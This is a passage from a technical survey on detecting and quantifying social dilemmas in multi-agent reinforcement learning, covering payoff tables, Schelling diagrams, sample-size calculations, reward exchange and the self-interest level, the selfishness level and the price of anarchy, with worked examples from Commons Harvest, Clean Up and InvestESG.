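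Clustering can separate cooperation from defection without anyone defining them first. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for this called GameDistill. Randomly initialised agents play the Coin Game, and the program saves the last three states before each reward. A neural network learns to predict both players' rewards and the coin's colour from these short sequences. The program then sorts the network's internal representations of the sequences into two clusters and trains one policy to imitate the actions in each. When each policy played alone on the board, the first took 8.4% of the other player's coins and the second took 99.4%, so the clusters matched cooperation and defection well. But the program always forms exactly two clusters, so finding two behaviours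 is not evidence that the environment is a social dilemma.

A similar check is useful for every method. A policy labelled cooperative should behave cooperatively in the environment under test, and cooperative and defecting policies should be about equally competent at everything else. Otherwise, differences between payoffs in the table may reflect skill rather than cooperation.

### Starting states and discounting

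The definition requires the conditions to hold from only one state, so a test's result can depend on where the game starts. In Commons Harvest, a test that starts with full patches can detect a dilemma, but all four payoffs are zero if players have already stripped every patch. The safest choice is to average the payoffs over the starting states that agents will face in training.

Discounting can also change the result. The definition uses discounted returns, but researchers often fill the table with the undiscounted total of rewards per episode. Suppose two greedy harvesters each collect 10 apples in the first 10 steps and nothing afterwards, while two careful harvesters each collect an apple every 20 steps for 1,000 steps. The careful harvesters get 50 apples each and the greedy ones get 10, so mutual cooperation appears far better. With γ = 0.99, however, the discounted returns are about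 5.5 for careful harvesting and 9.6 for greedy harvesting, so the first condition, R > P, fails. Agents learn to increase the discounted return, although the designer probably cares about the undiscounted total. If the two measures lead to different conclusions, the researcher should report both.

### How many episodes to run

Each cell of the table is an average payoff over a limited number of episodes. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, define it as the sum of a player's payoffs over N simulation runs, divided by N. The error in this average matters most when two payoffs are close, because the type of game depends only on which payoff is larger.

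Suppose the true values are T = 3.2, R = 3.0, P = 1 and S = 0, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with weak greed. If the estimate of T falls below that of R, the greed disappears and the game looks like a Stag Hunt. With n independent episodes in each cell, the standard error of the difference T − R is √(2/n). For the true difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors,

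0.2 = 2√(2/n), so n = 200.

In general, each cell requires 8σ²/Δ² episodes, where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference to detect. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many episodes.

| Episodes per cell | Standard error of T − R | Chance that the sign is wrong | Chance that the estimate exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 22% | 11% |
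| 100 | 0.14 | 8% | 28% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 2% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 80% |

With 200 episodes, the estimated difference nearly always has the right sign, but it exceeds two standard errors only half the time, because the true difference is exactly two standard errors at that sample size. Exceeding two standard errors in 80% of repeated tests requires about 400 episodes. Playing matched episodes with the same random events can reduce this number. If the returns in the two cells then have a correlation of 0.5, half as many episodes are enough.

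Running more episodes does not remove the differences between training runs. Suppose a researcher trains five independent pairs of policies for each cell, whose true average returns have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with unlimited episodes, the standard error of T − R stays at about 0.19, almost as large as the difference. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 18 independently trained pairs per cell. Leibo and colleagues draw policies from a set for this step, so their averages cover more than one training run.

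### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

With five players who can each cooperate or defect, a full payoff table has 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues replace it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which has two lines. C(x) is the average return of a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) is the average return of a defector in the same situation. If all cooperators are alike and all defectors are alike, only the number of cooperators matters, so five players require six cases, from no cooperators to five.

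The gap between the lines at a given x is what one player gains or loses by switching while everyone else stays the same. Fear means the D line is above the C line at the left of the diagram, and greed means it is above the C line at the right. The other two group conditions require the right end of the C line to be above the left ends of both lines.

For two players, the lines give the four payoffs: C(0) = S, C(1) = R, D(0) = P and D(1) = T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is always higher. In the Stag Hunt, D starts higher and ends lower, and in Chicken it starts lower and ends higher. The diagram also shows the equilibria. A group with k cooperators is stable if no cooperator gains by defecting, so C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1), and no defector gains by cooperating, so D(k) ≥ C(k).

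Comparing cooperators and defectors in the same group can suggest a temptation to defect that doesn't exist. Suppose each contribution of 1 unit in the five-player public goods dilemma produces 6 units for the group instead of 3. A contributor gets back 1.2 units from its own contribution, so a player earns more by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet in every mixed group, those who contribute nothing still earn 1 unit more than those who contribute. The diagram avoids this error because it compares a cooperator in a group with x + 1 cooperators to a defector in a group with x.

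Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for all nine environments in SocialJax, averaging over 30 episodes. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns because it took the last apples in each patch and the cooperators held back even more when it was present. In a version with two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to do this much damage, because a lone defector that emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other. All the Commons Harvest diagrams show fear without greed, so an agent does better to cooperate if everyone else does.

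Clean Up shows greed. At least three of the seven players must clean before apples grow, and once enough others are cleaning, a player earns more by staying in the orchard. When exactly two others clean, however, no apples grow unless the player joins them, so cleaning is its better choice if it manages to eat any. This resembles Chicken, since each player prefers to eat while others clean. *OpenSocialJax* also finds greed without fear in its own five-player version, where a lone cleaner among defectors earns more than a defector when nobody cleans. Its diagram covers only three random seeds, so small gaps between the lines are uncertain.

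Guo and colleagues also assign each environment a classic game, which can be compared with the environment's diagram. Four of the environments work as follows. In Coop Mining, players mine iron alone for 1 point, or gold in groups of two to four for 8 points each. In Mushrooms, some mushrooms benefit only the player who eats them, while others benefit only the rest of the group. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when a player gives it away. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, which determine their payoffs when they meet.

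| Environment | Assigned game | Motives in that game | Motive in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma | Greed and fear | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma | Greed and fear | Mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | Chicken | Greed | Fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt | Fear | Mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt | Fear | Fear |

The diagram clearly matches the label only for Gift Refinement. In Coop Mining, the label probably misses an effect that appears in the simulation, where cooperators concentrate on gold and leave more iron for a defector. In Coins, the label is more convincing than the diagram, because the rules of the game create as much greed as fear, as calculated earlier. The selfish policies in the test may have been too unskilled to benefit from exploiting a cooperator.

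### A Stag Hunt on a grid

Even correctly identifying an environment as a social dilemma may not explain what agents learn in it. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents see the whole grid, which contains a stag and two plants. Each agent gets 25 if both reach the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. An agent that has received a reward stays frozen until the other receives one too, and then the episode ends, so each episode resembles a single round of the matrix game.

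The researchers created eight variants by changing three settings: whether the agents start in fixed corners or at random positions, whether the stag starts in the centre or at a random position, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random. In each variant, they trained five pairs of independent learners for 4 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. In five variants, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always foraged and earned a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. Training for 12 times as long and searching over learning settings did not help.

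Yasir and colleagues obtained cooperators for these three variants by first training agents with no reward for foraging and a small penalty for each step. They then restored the original rewards and continued training. The agents kept hunting part of the time, which shows that the learning algorithm could represent a better policy than the one it had found. These cooperators and the original foragers then played one another, and each cell of the payoff table averages 5,000 episodes. The values below are means over the two players. The last column gives the tipping point, calculated with the earlier formula, which is the rate of partner cooperation above which cooperating earns more reward than defecting.

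| Variant (all with a randomly moving stag) | R | T | P | S | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in the rules | 25 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 12% |
| Fixed agents, fixed stag start | 15.28 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 0.37 | 11% |
| Random agents, fixed stag start | 10.79 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 0.52 | 14% |
| Random agents, random stag start | 8.38 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 0.38 | 19% |

All three tables are Stag Hunts, and the gaps are large enough that sampling error is a minor concern. But the cooperators often failed to catch the stag together. An agent gets 25 for a joint capture and at most 2 otherwise, so the values of R imply that two cooperators succeeded in about 60% of episodes in the first variant and 30% in the last. Cooperators evidently foraged in many of the other episodes, which is why S is above zero even though a lone hunter who reaches the stag gets −1. The measured fear is therefore only about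 half of what the rules imply.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that the agents reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, but by the usual criterion hunting is risk-dominant here. Against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage, a hunter in the first variant averages 7.8 and a forager 2.0. The tipping points are so low that learners who started by choosing at random between ready-made hunting and foraging policies would soon learn to hunt. The actual agents started without such policies. Two untrained agents rarely reach a moving stag at the same moment, so an agent that reaches it usually loses 1 point, and the agents probably learned to avoid the stag before they could learn to catch it.

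A further experiment supports this explanation. Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. Fear of being let down by a partner cannot affect such a controller, yet it did poorly in the same three variants. The difficulty of finding and carrying out a joint hunt therefore seems to matter more than the conflict of incentives. The researchers also claim that similar payoff tables can lead to very different behaviour. This is plausible, but they built no tables for the five variants where agents did learn to hunt, so there is no direct comparison.

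### Policies that nobody tried

The main weakness of the method is that its result applies only to the policies in the table. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets need not include every possible policy. Leaving policies out can change which game the method identifies, even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table below, the defecting policy always defects, while the cooperative policy varies.

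| Cooperative policy | R | T | P | S | Apparent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, γ = 0.8 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Tit-for-tat, γ = 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Stag Hunt |
| Tit-for-tat, γ = 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Stag Hunt |

The first two rows describe the same environment. Tit-for-tat removes the greed because it retaliates, but it behaves exactly like unconditional cooperation when it meets another cooperator, so a researcher who classifies policies only by how they treat cooperators would miss the difference. Both verdicts are correct. Two agents that can only cooperate or defect unconditionally face a Prisoner's Dilemma, while two agents that can choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection face a Stag Hunt.

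The last row is a more serious problem. It shows no greed, yet alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.81 against tit-for-tat at this discount factor. The table doesn't show this profitable deviation because it leaves out the alternating policy.

Best-response training can test whether mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable. The researcher freezes the cooperative policy and trains a new agent against it on that agent's own reward. If the new agent earns more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, it has found a profitable deviation. The researcher then trains another agent against the frozen defecting policy. If that agent earns more than P, the payoff for mutual defection, it has found a policy that does better against a defector than defecting does, and the researcher can tell from its behaviour whether that policy is cooperative. Because the partner is frozen,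 each new agent learns in a stationary environment. Failing to find a better response doesn't prove that none exists, since the training may have been inadequate.

Badjatiya and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in the Coin Game. Their learner defected both against a partner that always cooperated and against one that always defected. This points to both greed and fear, as expected from the rules, whereas the SocialJax diagram for Coins shows only fear. Badjatiya and colleagues used a different version of the game, with a three-by-three board and one coin at a time. At each step, their learner could choose only between the actions given by its cooperative and selfish policies, so it could not have discovered a wholly different way to play.

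Outside research on social dilemmas, analysts often expand the table in rounds. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013), a study of network routing, starts with the most obvious strategies, solves the small game they form, uses the solution to propose new strategies, and repeats. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) examine how to choose which strategies to add. They compare sets of strategies by regret, which is the most a player could gain by switching to any strategy in the full game. In the example above, two tit-for-tat players at γ = 0.6 have a regret of 0.31, because either could raise its payoff from 7.5 to 7.81 by switching. A small regret means that the omitted policies matter little, even if the table contains only a few policies.

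Calculating regret exactly requires the best response in the full game, which is rarely available for large environments, so in practice researchers have to rely on the best response that training can find. The table also grows quickly with the number of players. With two interchangeable players, ten policies form 55 different pairings, which take 11,000 episodes at 200 per pairing. With seven players, they form 11,440 line-ups, which would take almost 2.3 million episodes. For large groups, it is more practical to keep the two lines of the Schelling diagram and train one new agent against each of several fixed line-ups.

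## Measuring how far individual and group interests diverge

A payoff table shows whether agents have a motive to defect, but the sizes of greed and fear mean little on their own. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes both motives ten times larger without changing any agent's best choice. A more useful measure compares what an agent gains by defecting with what the others lose. One way to do this is to let agents share their rewards and find how much sharing it takes before they all prefer to cooperate.

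### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call such an arrangement reward exchange. Before the game starts, every agent commits to keep a share s of its reward and to divide the rest equally among the others. In a group of n agents, agent i, whose own reward is rᵢ, then ends up with

s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

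If s = 1, each agent receives only its own reward. If s = 1/n, all agents receive the same team reward, in which everyone's reward counts equally. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. At s*, an agent may be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but if agents keep slightly less, cooperation is strictly better.

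With two players, exchange does not change R or P, because both players have the same reward in those outcomes. T becomes sT + (1 − s)S, and S becomes sS + (1 − s)T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives:

| Share kept, s | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Chicken |
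| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Not a dilemma |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5s, so cooperation is better if s is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5(1 − s) and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better if s is below 0.8. Both conditions hold only when s is below 0.6, so s* = 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8, sharing has removed the incentive to defect against a defector (fear) but not the incentive to defect against a cooperator (greed), and the game becomes Chicken. One of two independent learners would then learn to cooperate and the other to exploit it, instead of both defecting.

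In other games, greed disappears before fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with weak greed from the previous section (T = 3.2, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), greed disappears once s falls below 0.94, but fear remains until s falls below 0.69. Between these values the game is a Stag Hunt, and s* is 0.69.

In Chicken, the only incentive that has to be removed is greed, the temptation to drive on when the partner swerves. If the partner drives on, swerving is better at any s. If the partner swerves, swerving earns 3 and driving on earns 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s, so swerving is better when s is below 2/3. The self-interest level is therefore 2/3.

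For a public goods game, take the five players who can each give up 1 unit to produce 3 units for the group. A contribution changes the contributor's own reward by −0.4 and raises each of the other four rewards by 0.6. After exchange, the contributor's gain is

−0.4s + (1 − s)/4 × 2.4 = 0.6 − s,

so s* = 0.6. In general, s* = k/n when each unit contributed produces k units for a group of n. As *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out, the game is a dilemma only if k lies between 1 and n. Above n, contributing pays without any sharing.

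Some contributions may be worth more than others. Suppose the first half unit from each of the five players produces four times its amount, and the second half unit produces twice its amount. Players who keep between 0.4 and 0.8 of their rewards will contribute half a unit, and only those who keep less than 0.4 will contribute the full unit. A group can therefore look cooperative even when its players keep too much of their rewards to cooperate fully.

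### Why equal sharing does not resolve the Stag Hunt

If the players in the Stag Hunt split their total reward equally, a lone hunter and its partner each get 1.5. This is less than the 2 each would get from mutual defection, because a lone hunter lowers the group's total from 4 to 3. Cooperation is therefore not dominant even with a team reward. An agent that cares only about the total should catch a hare if it expects its partner to do so.

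Willis and colleagues exclude such games by definition. They call a game a social dilemma only if each additional cooperator raises the group's total reward, whatever the others do, which guarantees that s* is at least 1/n. In their Stag Hunt, mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of the 2 in the table used here, so a lone hunter raises the total from 2 to 3, and s* is 2/3. With the table used here, cooperation becomes dominant only if each player keeps less than a third of its reward, and so gives more weight to the partner's reward than to its own.

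Learners may need much less sharing than this. In this Stag Hunt, the tipping point for the partner's rate of cooperation is s − 1/3. Two agents that start by choosing at random each cooperate half the time, which is above the tipping point if s is less than 5/6, so they learn to cooperate if each gives away just over a sixth of its reward. The self-interest level is a stricter standard because it requires cooperation to be the better choice against every partner, including one that never cooperates.

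### Group size and the structure of payments

As groups grow, equal exchange usually requires agents to give away more. Willis and colleagues analyse a game in which a cooperator gives up 1 to provide the others with a total benefit of 3. If the others share this benefit equally, s* is 3/(n + 2), which is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/3 for seven.

If the players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, equal exchange gives the same values, but most of the reward each player gives away goes to players whose cooperation doesn't benefit it. A better contract has each player give a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation does, so everyone can keep 3/4, however large the ring. Willis and colleagues call the largest share that everyone can keep under any such contract the general self-interest level, and compute it by linear programming. For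 one test game with 17 players this took about 86 seconds, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

Equal exchange also does not determine which players take which roles. In another of their examples, three players together earn 7 if exactly two cooperate, but 6 if all three do. With s at 3/5, it is an equilibrium for any two players to cooperate while the third defects, but the players have no basis for choosing which two. Clean Up poses a similar problem, since the group needs some players to clean and others to eat.

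### Estimating the level in grid worlds

In a Markov game, cooperation comes in degrees and nobody can list every policy, so researchers have to estimate s* from training. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, developed a method for this and applied it to Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each with seven agents, and to Externality Mushrooms with five. Their procedure has three stages:

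1. Train one agent alone, then add players one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent learns from its own reward.
2. Continue training the resulting policies while lowering s in steps.
3. Compare the group's total reward at the end of each step. The estimate of s* is the largest s whose average is not significantly below the best one.

Adding players gradually lets agents learn how the environment works before they have to deal with a full group. Clean Up needed further changes, because at the normal settings a single agent cannot clean as fast as the river gets dirty. The researchers scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players, and capped pollution during the first agent's training so that any cleaning made some apples grow. All agents therefore knew how to clean before they had to settle who would do it.

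The second stage starts with selfish policies. The researchers argue that if sharing rewards makes even these policies cooperative, cooperation is probably the only outcome learning leads to. They lowered s through nine values, chosen so that the ratio of an agent's weight on its own reward to its weight on any one other agent's reward fell from 20 to 1. With seven agents, a ratio of 3 corresponds to s = 0.33 and a ratio of 2.5 to s = 0.29. They trained the agents for 18 million environment steps at each value and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

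In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss caused by its own overharvesting. In one recorded run of Clean Up, three of the selfish agents cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and ate nothing, receiving only its share of what the others collected.

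The table gives the average total reward for values of s near the threshold, with standard deviations in brackets. The p-values come from Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, here the best average.

| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | p | Clean Up | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
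| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | | | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

Willis and colleagues treat an average as worse than the best if the p-value for the difference is below 0.1. They estimate that s* lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

### What five seeds can show

The Commons Harvest result is the clearer of the two. Total reward rises by 245 between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, about three times the standard error of the difference, and all five seeds recovered by 0.29. But if each run had a 55% chance of success, all five would succeed 5% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that selfish agents can escape at this level of sharing, but five runs are too few to show that they always will.

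These data do not establish that Clean Up needs more sharing than Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, the average results at 0.29 and 0.25 differ by only about 1.7 standard errors. With the more common threshold of p = 0.05, the average at 0.29 would no longer count as worse, and the estimate would become 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The reference is also probably too high, because it is the highest of several noisy averages. The results at the three smallest shares average about 4,405, and the result at 0.29 is only about one standard error lower.

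The tolerance rule also counts any difference the test fails to detect as equality. With fewer seeds, the test would miss more real shortfalls and the estimate of s* would tend to rise. Training at each value of s continues from the policies learned at the previous value, so the policies at s = 0.29 had trained for 18 million steps longer than those at 0.33. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

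In a separate experiment that partly addresses this last problem, Willis and colleagues started again from agents that had only trained alone, and kept s fixed throughout. The agents did not learn to cooperate without exchange, but they did learn to at the estimated s* and with a team reward. They also learned to cooperate, more slowly, when s was slightly above the estimate, so the threshold depends on where learning starts, as it does in the Stag Hunt.

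Researchers would need a tolerance even with more seeds. Suppose seven users share a resource, and each earns its own harvest multiplied by 1 − X, where X is the total harvest. The group does best at X = 1/2. With reward exchange, the users' equilibrium is X = 7s/(1 + 7s), which equals 1/2 only if s = 1/7, the team reward. If a loss of 10% is acceptable, however, s can be as high as 0.27. A tolerance of 5% lowers this to 0.23, and a tolerance of 1% to 0.17. Near the optimum, harvesting slightly more barely reduces the group's total reward but still benefits the harvester, so there is no sharp threshold and the researcher has to choose a tolerance.

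The optimum is also uncertain in a grid world. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less in total than one agent on its own, so they would all have been better off if one had harvested and the other six had stayed in a corner. The estimate of s* is therefore based on the best result these learners achieved, which was well below the best possible.

### Externality Mushrooms

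Reward exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms, and performance fell slightly as agents shared more. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points shared equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among the other four. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Willis and colleagues conclude that eating green mushrooms is in an agent's own interest, even though each gives its eater only 0.4 points. The other agents eat the green mushrooms that grow as a result, and the first agent gets 0.4 points from each of those too.

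Agents that trained in the full group from the start did not discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that first trained alone did, probably because a green mushroom gives its eater the full 2 points when there is no one to share with. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of policy, agents generally earned more with the more cooperative one, and the group did best with one defector. The researchers therefore do not count the environment as a social dilemma. Ordinary learners scored low because they failed to learn, and giving them a larger share of other agents' rewards does not correct this.

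In their test of Commons Harvest, defecting earned an agent more reward however many others cooperated, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it did so only when few others cooperated (fear without greed). The two teams trained their cooperators and defectors differently, so the results may differ more because of the policies than because of the environment.

### The selfishness level

An older measure adds a bonus to each player's payoff instead of redistributing rewards. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give every player an extra α times the social welfare. The selfishness level is the smallest α for which some outcome with the highest social welfare is a Nash equilibrium. For two-player dilemmas in which T exceeds R, it equals

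(T − R) / (2R − T − S),

which is the player's gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the group's loss. This gives 2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 for Chicken. If T does not exceed R, the level is 0.

A player with such a bonus gives weight 1 + α to its own payoff and α to everyone else's. Reward exchange produces the same proportions when s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα). An α of 2 corresponds to s = 0.6 and an α of 1 to s = 2/3, so the two measures agree on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. They also agree on the public goods game, where α is 0.2.

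The measures differ when fear of being exploited is the last obstacle to cooperation, because the selfishness level only requires mutual cooperation to be one of the equilibria. The Stag Hunt therefore scores 0, the same as a game without any dilemma. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) show in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* that the smallest bonus that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt if P exceeds T − R, with payoffs shifted so that S = 0. In the version with weak greed, for example, the selfishness level is only 0.07, but an agent that expects defection still does better to defect even with that bonus.

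Apt and Schäfer also find that the selfishness level of the Tragedy of the Commons is infinite. The harvesting example above shows how this can happen, because a tiny increase in harvest brings a gain that is very large relative to the loss. Roesch and colleagues extend the measure to two-player Markov games by taking its highest value over all states where a dilemma arises, so a single opportunity for exploitation can determine the result. They did not calculate it for Clean Up and Harvest because of its complexity, and instead set α by hand. A value of 100, which makes each agent's reward almost a team reward, clearly raised social welfare in both games.

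### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when nobody coordinates it. It is the highest possible social welfare divided by the social welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. In games where players minimize a quantity such as travel time, it is the worst equilibrium's total divided by the lowest possible total. Garrido-Merchán illustrates it with Pigou's network, a standard example from the study of traffic. Drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one whose travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it. All of them choose the second road and take an hour. If half used each road, the average would fall to its minimum of 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Better training cannot reduce this loss, because each driver is already making its best choice.

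The next table compares the three measures, counting only equilibria in which players do not randomise. In the public goods game, each player starts with 1 unit. The coordination game is the earlier one that pays each player 3 for matching on one action and 1 for matching on the other.

| Game | Self-interest level | Selfishness level | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
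| Chicken | 2/3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt | None between 1/2 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Public goods, five players | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Pure coordination | None | 0 | 3 |

The coordination game has the same price of anarchy as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its players always receive identical payoffs, so they have no conflict of interest and sharing rewards changes nothing. They do badly only if each expects the other to choose the worse action, in which case neither gains by switching alone. A price of anarchy above 1 therefore shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but the players' interests may still be aligned. Players can also have a coordination problem when the price of anarchy is 1. Willis and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a game in which both players receive 1 for matching on either action has a price of anarchy of 1, yet players who cannot coordinate may fail to match.

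The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma received an extra 10 points in every outcome, the price of anarchy would fall from 3 to about 1.2, while the other two measures would stay the same. Because the price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium, it may not reflect a typical one. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (Wesley and Brown, 2026) argues that the worst-case measure may be overrated, based on simulations of agents that repeatedly switch to their best response in randomly generated problems.

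### When climate investment is a dilemma

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov game as a social dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1. The paper applies this definition to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend part of their capital on climate mitigation, which lowers the risk of extreme heat, heavy rain and drought for every company.

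Their analysis also supplies what the ratio lacks, a direct comparison of individual and group incentives. They calculate how an additional unit of mitigation changes the expected capital of the company that pays for it, and how it changes the expected capital of all companies together. The second effect is always larger, because the other companies benefit without paying. This creates three cases:

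- If mitigation has little effect on climate risk, it costs more than it brings in even for the group, so there is no dilemma.
- If it has a moderate effect, it benefits the group but not the company that pays, so there is a dilemma.
- If it has a strong effect, companies invest in it out of self-interest.

The proof assumes that investors never move their money, that each investor funds a single company, and that nobody has invested in mitigation before. It shows that the middle range exists, but does not locate it in the full simulation. To locate it there, Duque and colleagues trained agents. At the default setting, the measured price of anarchy was close to 1, and even extreme rewards for funding climate-friendly companies hardly changed the outcome. With one company and one investor, where private and group interests coincide, mitigation rose sharply only when the researchers made it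 about 30 times as effective. This suggests that the default setting belongs to the first case, although the paper that introduced InvestESG had presented it as a social dilemma.

The original evidence included a Schelling diagram in which cooperators spent 0.5% of their capital on mitigation. Duque and colleagues found that when all agents cooperated this way, their total wealth was about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for agents trained with ordinary PPO. The policy labelled cooperative was therefore not the best one for the group.

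For the full simulation, they tried multipliers of 1, 50, 70 and 100 with ten seeds each, and chose 70 because it separated agents with different incentives most clearly. At this setting, investors with a reward for climate-friendly investment produced more total wealth than self-interested ones, as one would expect in a dilemma. But some of the wealth that self-interested agents failed to create was lost to waste rather than free-riding, because they spent too much on mitigation, at the wrong times, and without coordinating. Agents trained with a rule that takes account of the others' learning spent less on mitigation, became richer, and faced the same final climate risk. The price of anarchy combines such waste with the effects of conflicting interests in a single number.

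## Choosing a reward: own, shared or adjusted

The self-interest level is how much of its own reward an agent can keep before it prefers to defect. A designer who controls training can use this to choose a training reward, which doesn't have to be the reward the game gives. It can also include other agents' rewards, a penalty for inequality, or rewards that other agents transfer to the agent. These options differ in how they change incentives, what each agent has to observe, and whether they still work if only some agents use them.

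### Own reward and team reward

With own reward, agent i maximises rᵢ. It needs no information about the other agents and no agreement from them. This is enough for agents to learn to cooperate when cooperating already earns an agent more reward, as in Externality Mushrooms, or when learners in a Stag Hunt start out cooperating often enough.

With a team reward, every agent receives the average reward, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n. This requires someone to collect all the rewards and every agent to accept the average in place of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of its own reward that each agent keeps is then below the self-interest level, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

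In the Stag Hunt, a team reward does not make cooperation the better choice against every partner, but it lowers the rate of partner cooperation that an agent needs from 2/3 to 1/6. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. When the team reward is split equally, a lone hunter and its partner get 1.5 each, so hunting earns 4p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 2.5p, and catching a hare earns 1.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 0.5p. Hunting is better if 3p exceeds 0.5, which means p above 1/6. Two agents that start at p = 1/2 therefore learn to cooperate with a team reward and to defect without one. The share of all possible starting pairs that leads to cooperation rises from 2/9 to 17/18.

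Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a related result in 2017 for what they call generalized Stag Hunts. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes how the pair trained each agent on a weighted sum of its own and others' rewards, which made convergence to the good equilibrium more likely in both matrix and Markov versions of the game.

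In this Stag Hunt, the agents can reach mutual cooperation even if only one of them trains on the average reward. If both adjust at the same speed, they cooperate whenever their starting probabilities of hunting stag add up to more than 5/6, the sum of their two tipping points. If both start at 0.5, the agent trained on the average hunts stag more and more often. Its partner hunts stag slightly less often at first, then more often once the first agent's probability passes 2/3. The first agent has to observe its partner's reward but doesn't need its partner's agreement.

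In games with greed, one agent cannot bring about mutual cooperation just by switching to a team reward. If only one agent has a team reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learns to always cooperate and its partner learns to defect, so the agent earns 0 and its partner earns 5. In Chicken, the agent earns 1 and its partner earns 4.

### What a common score hides

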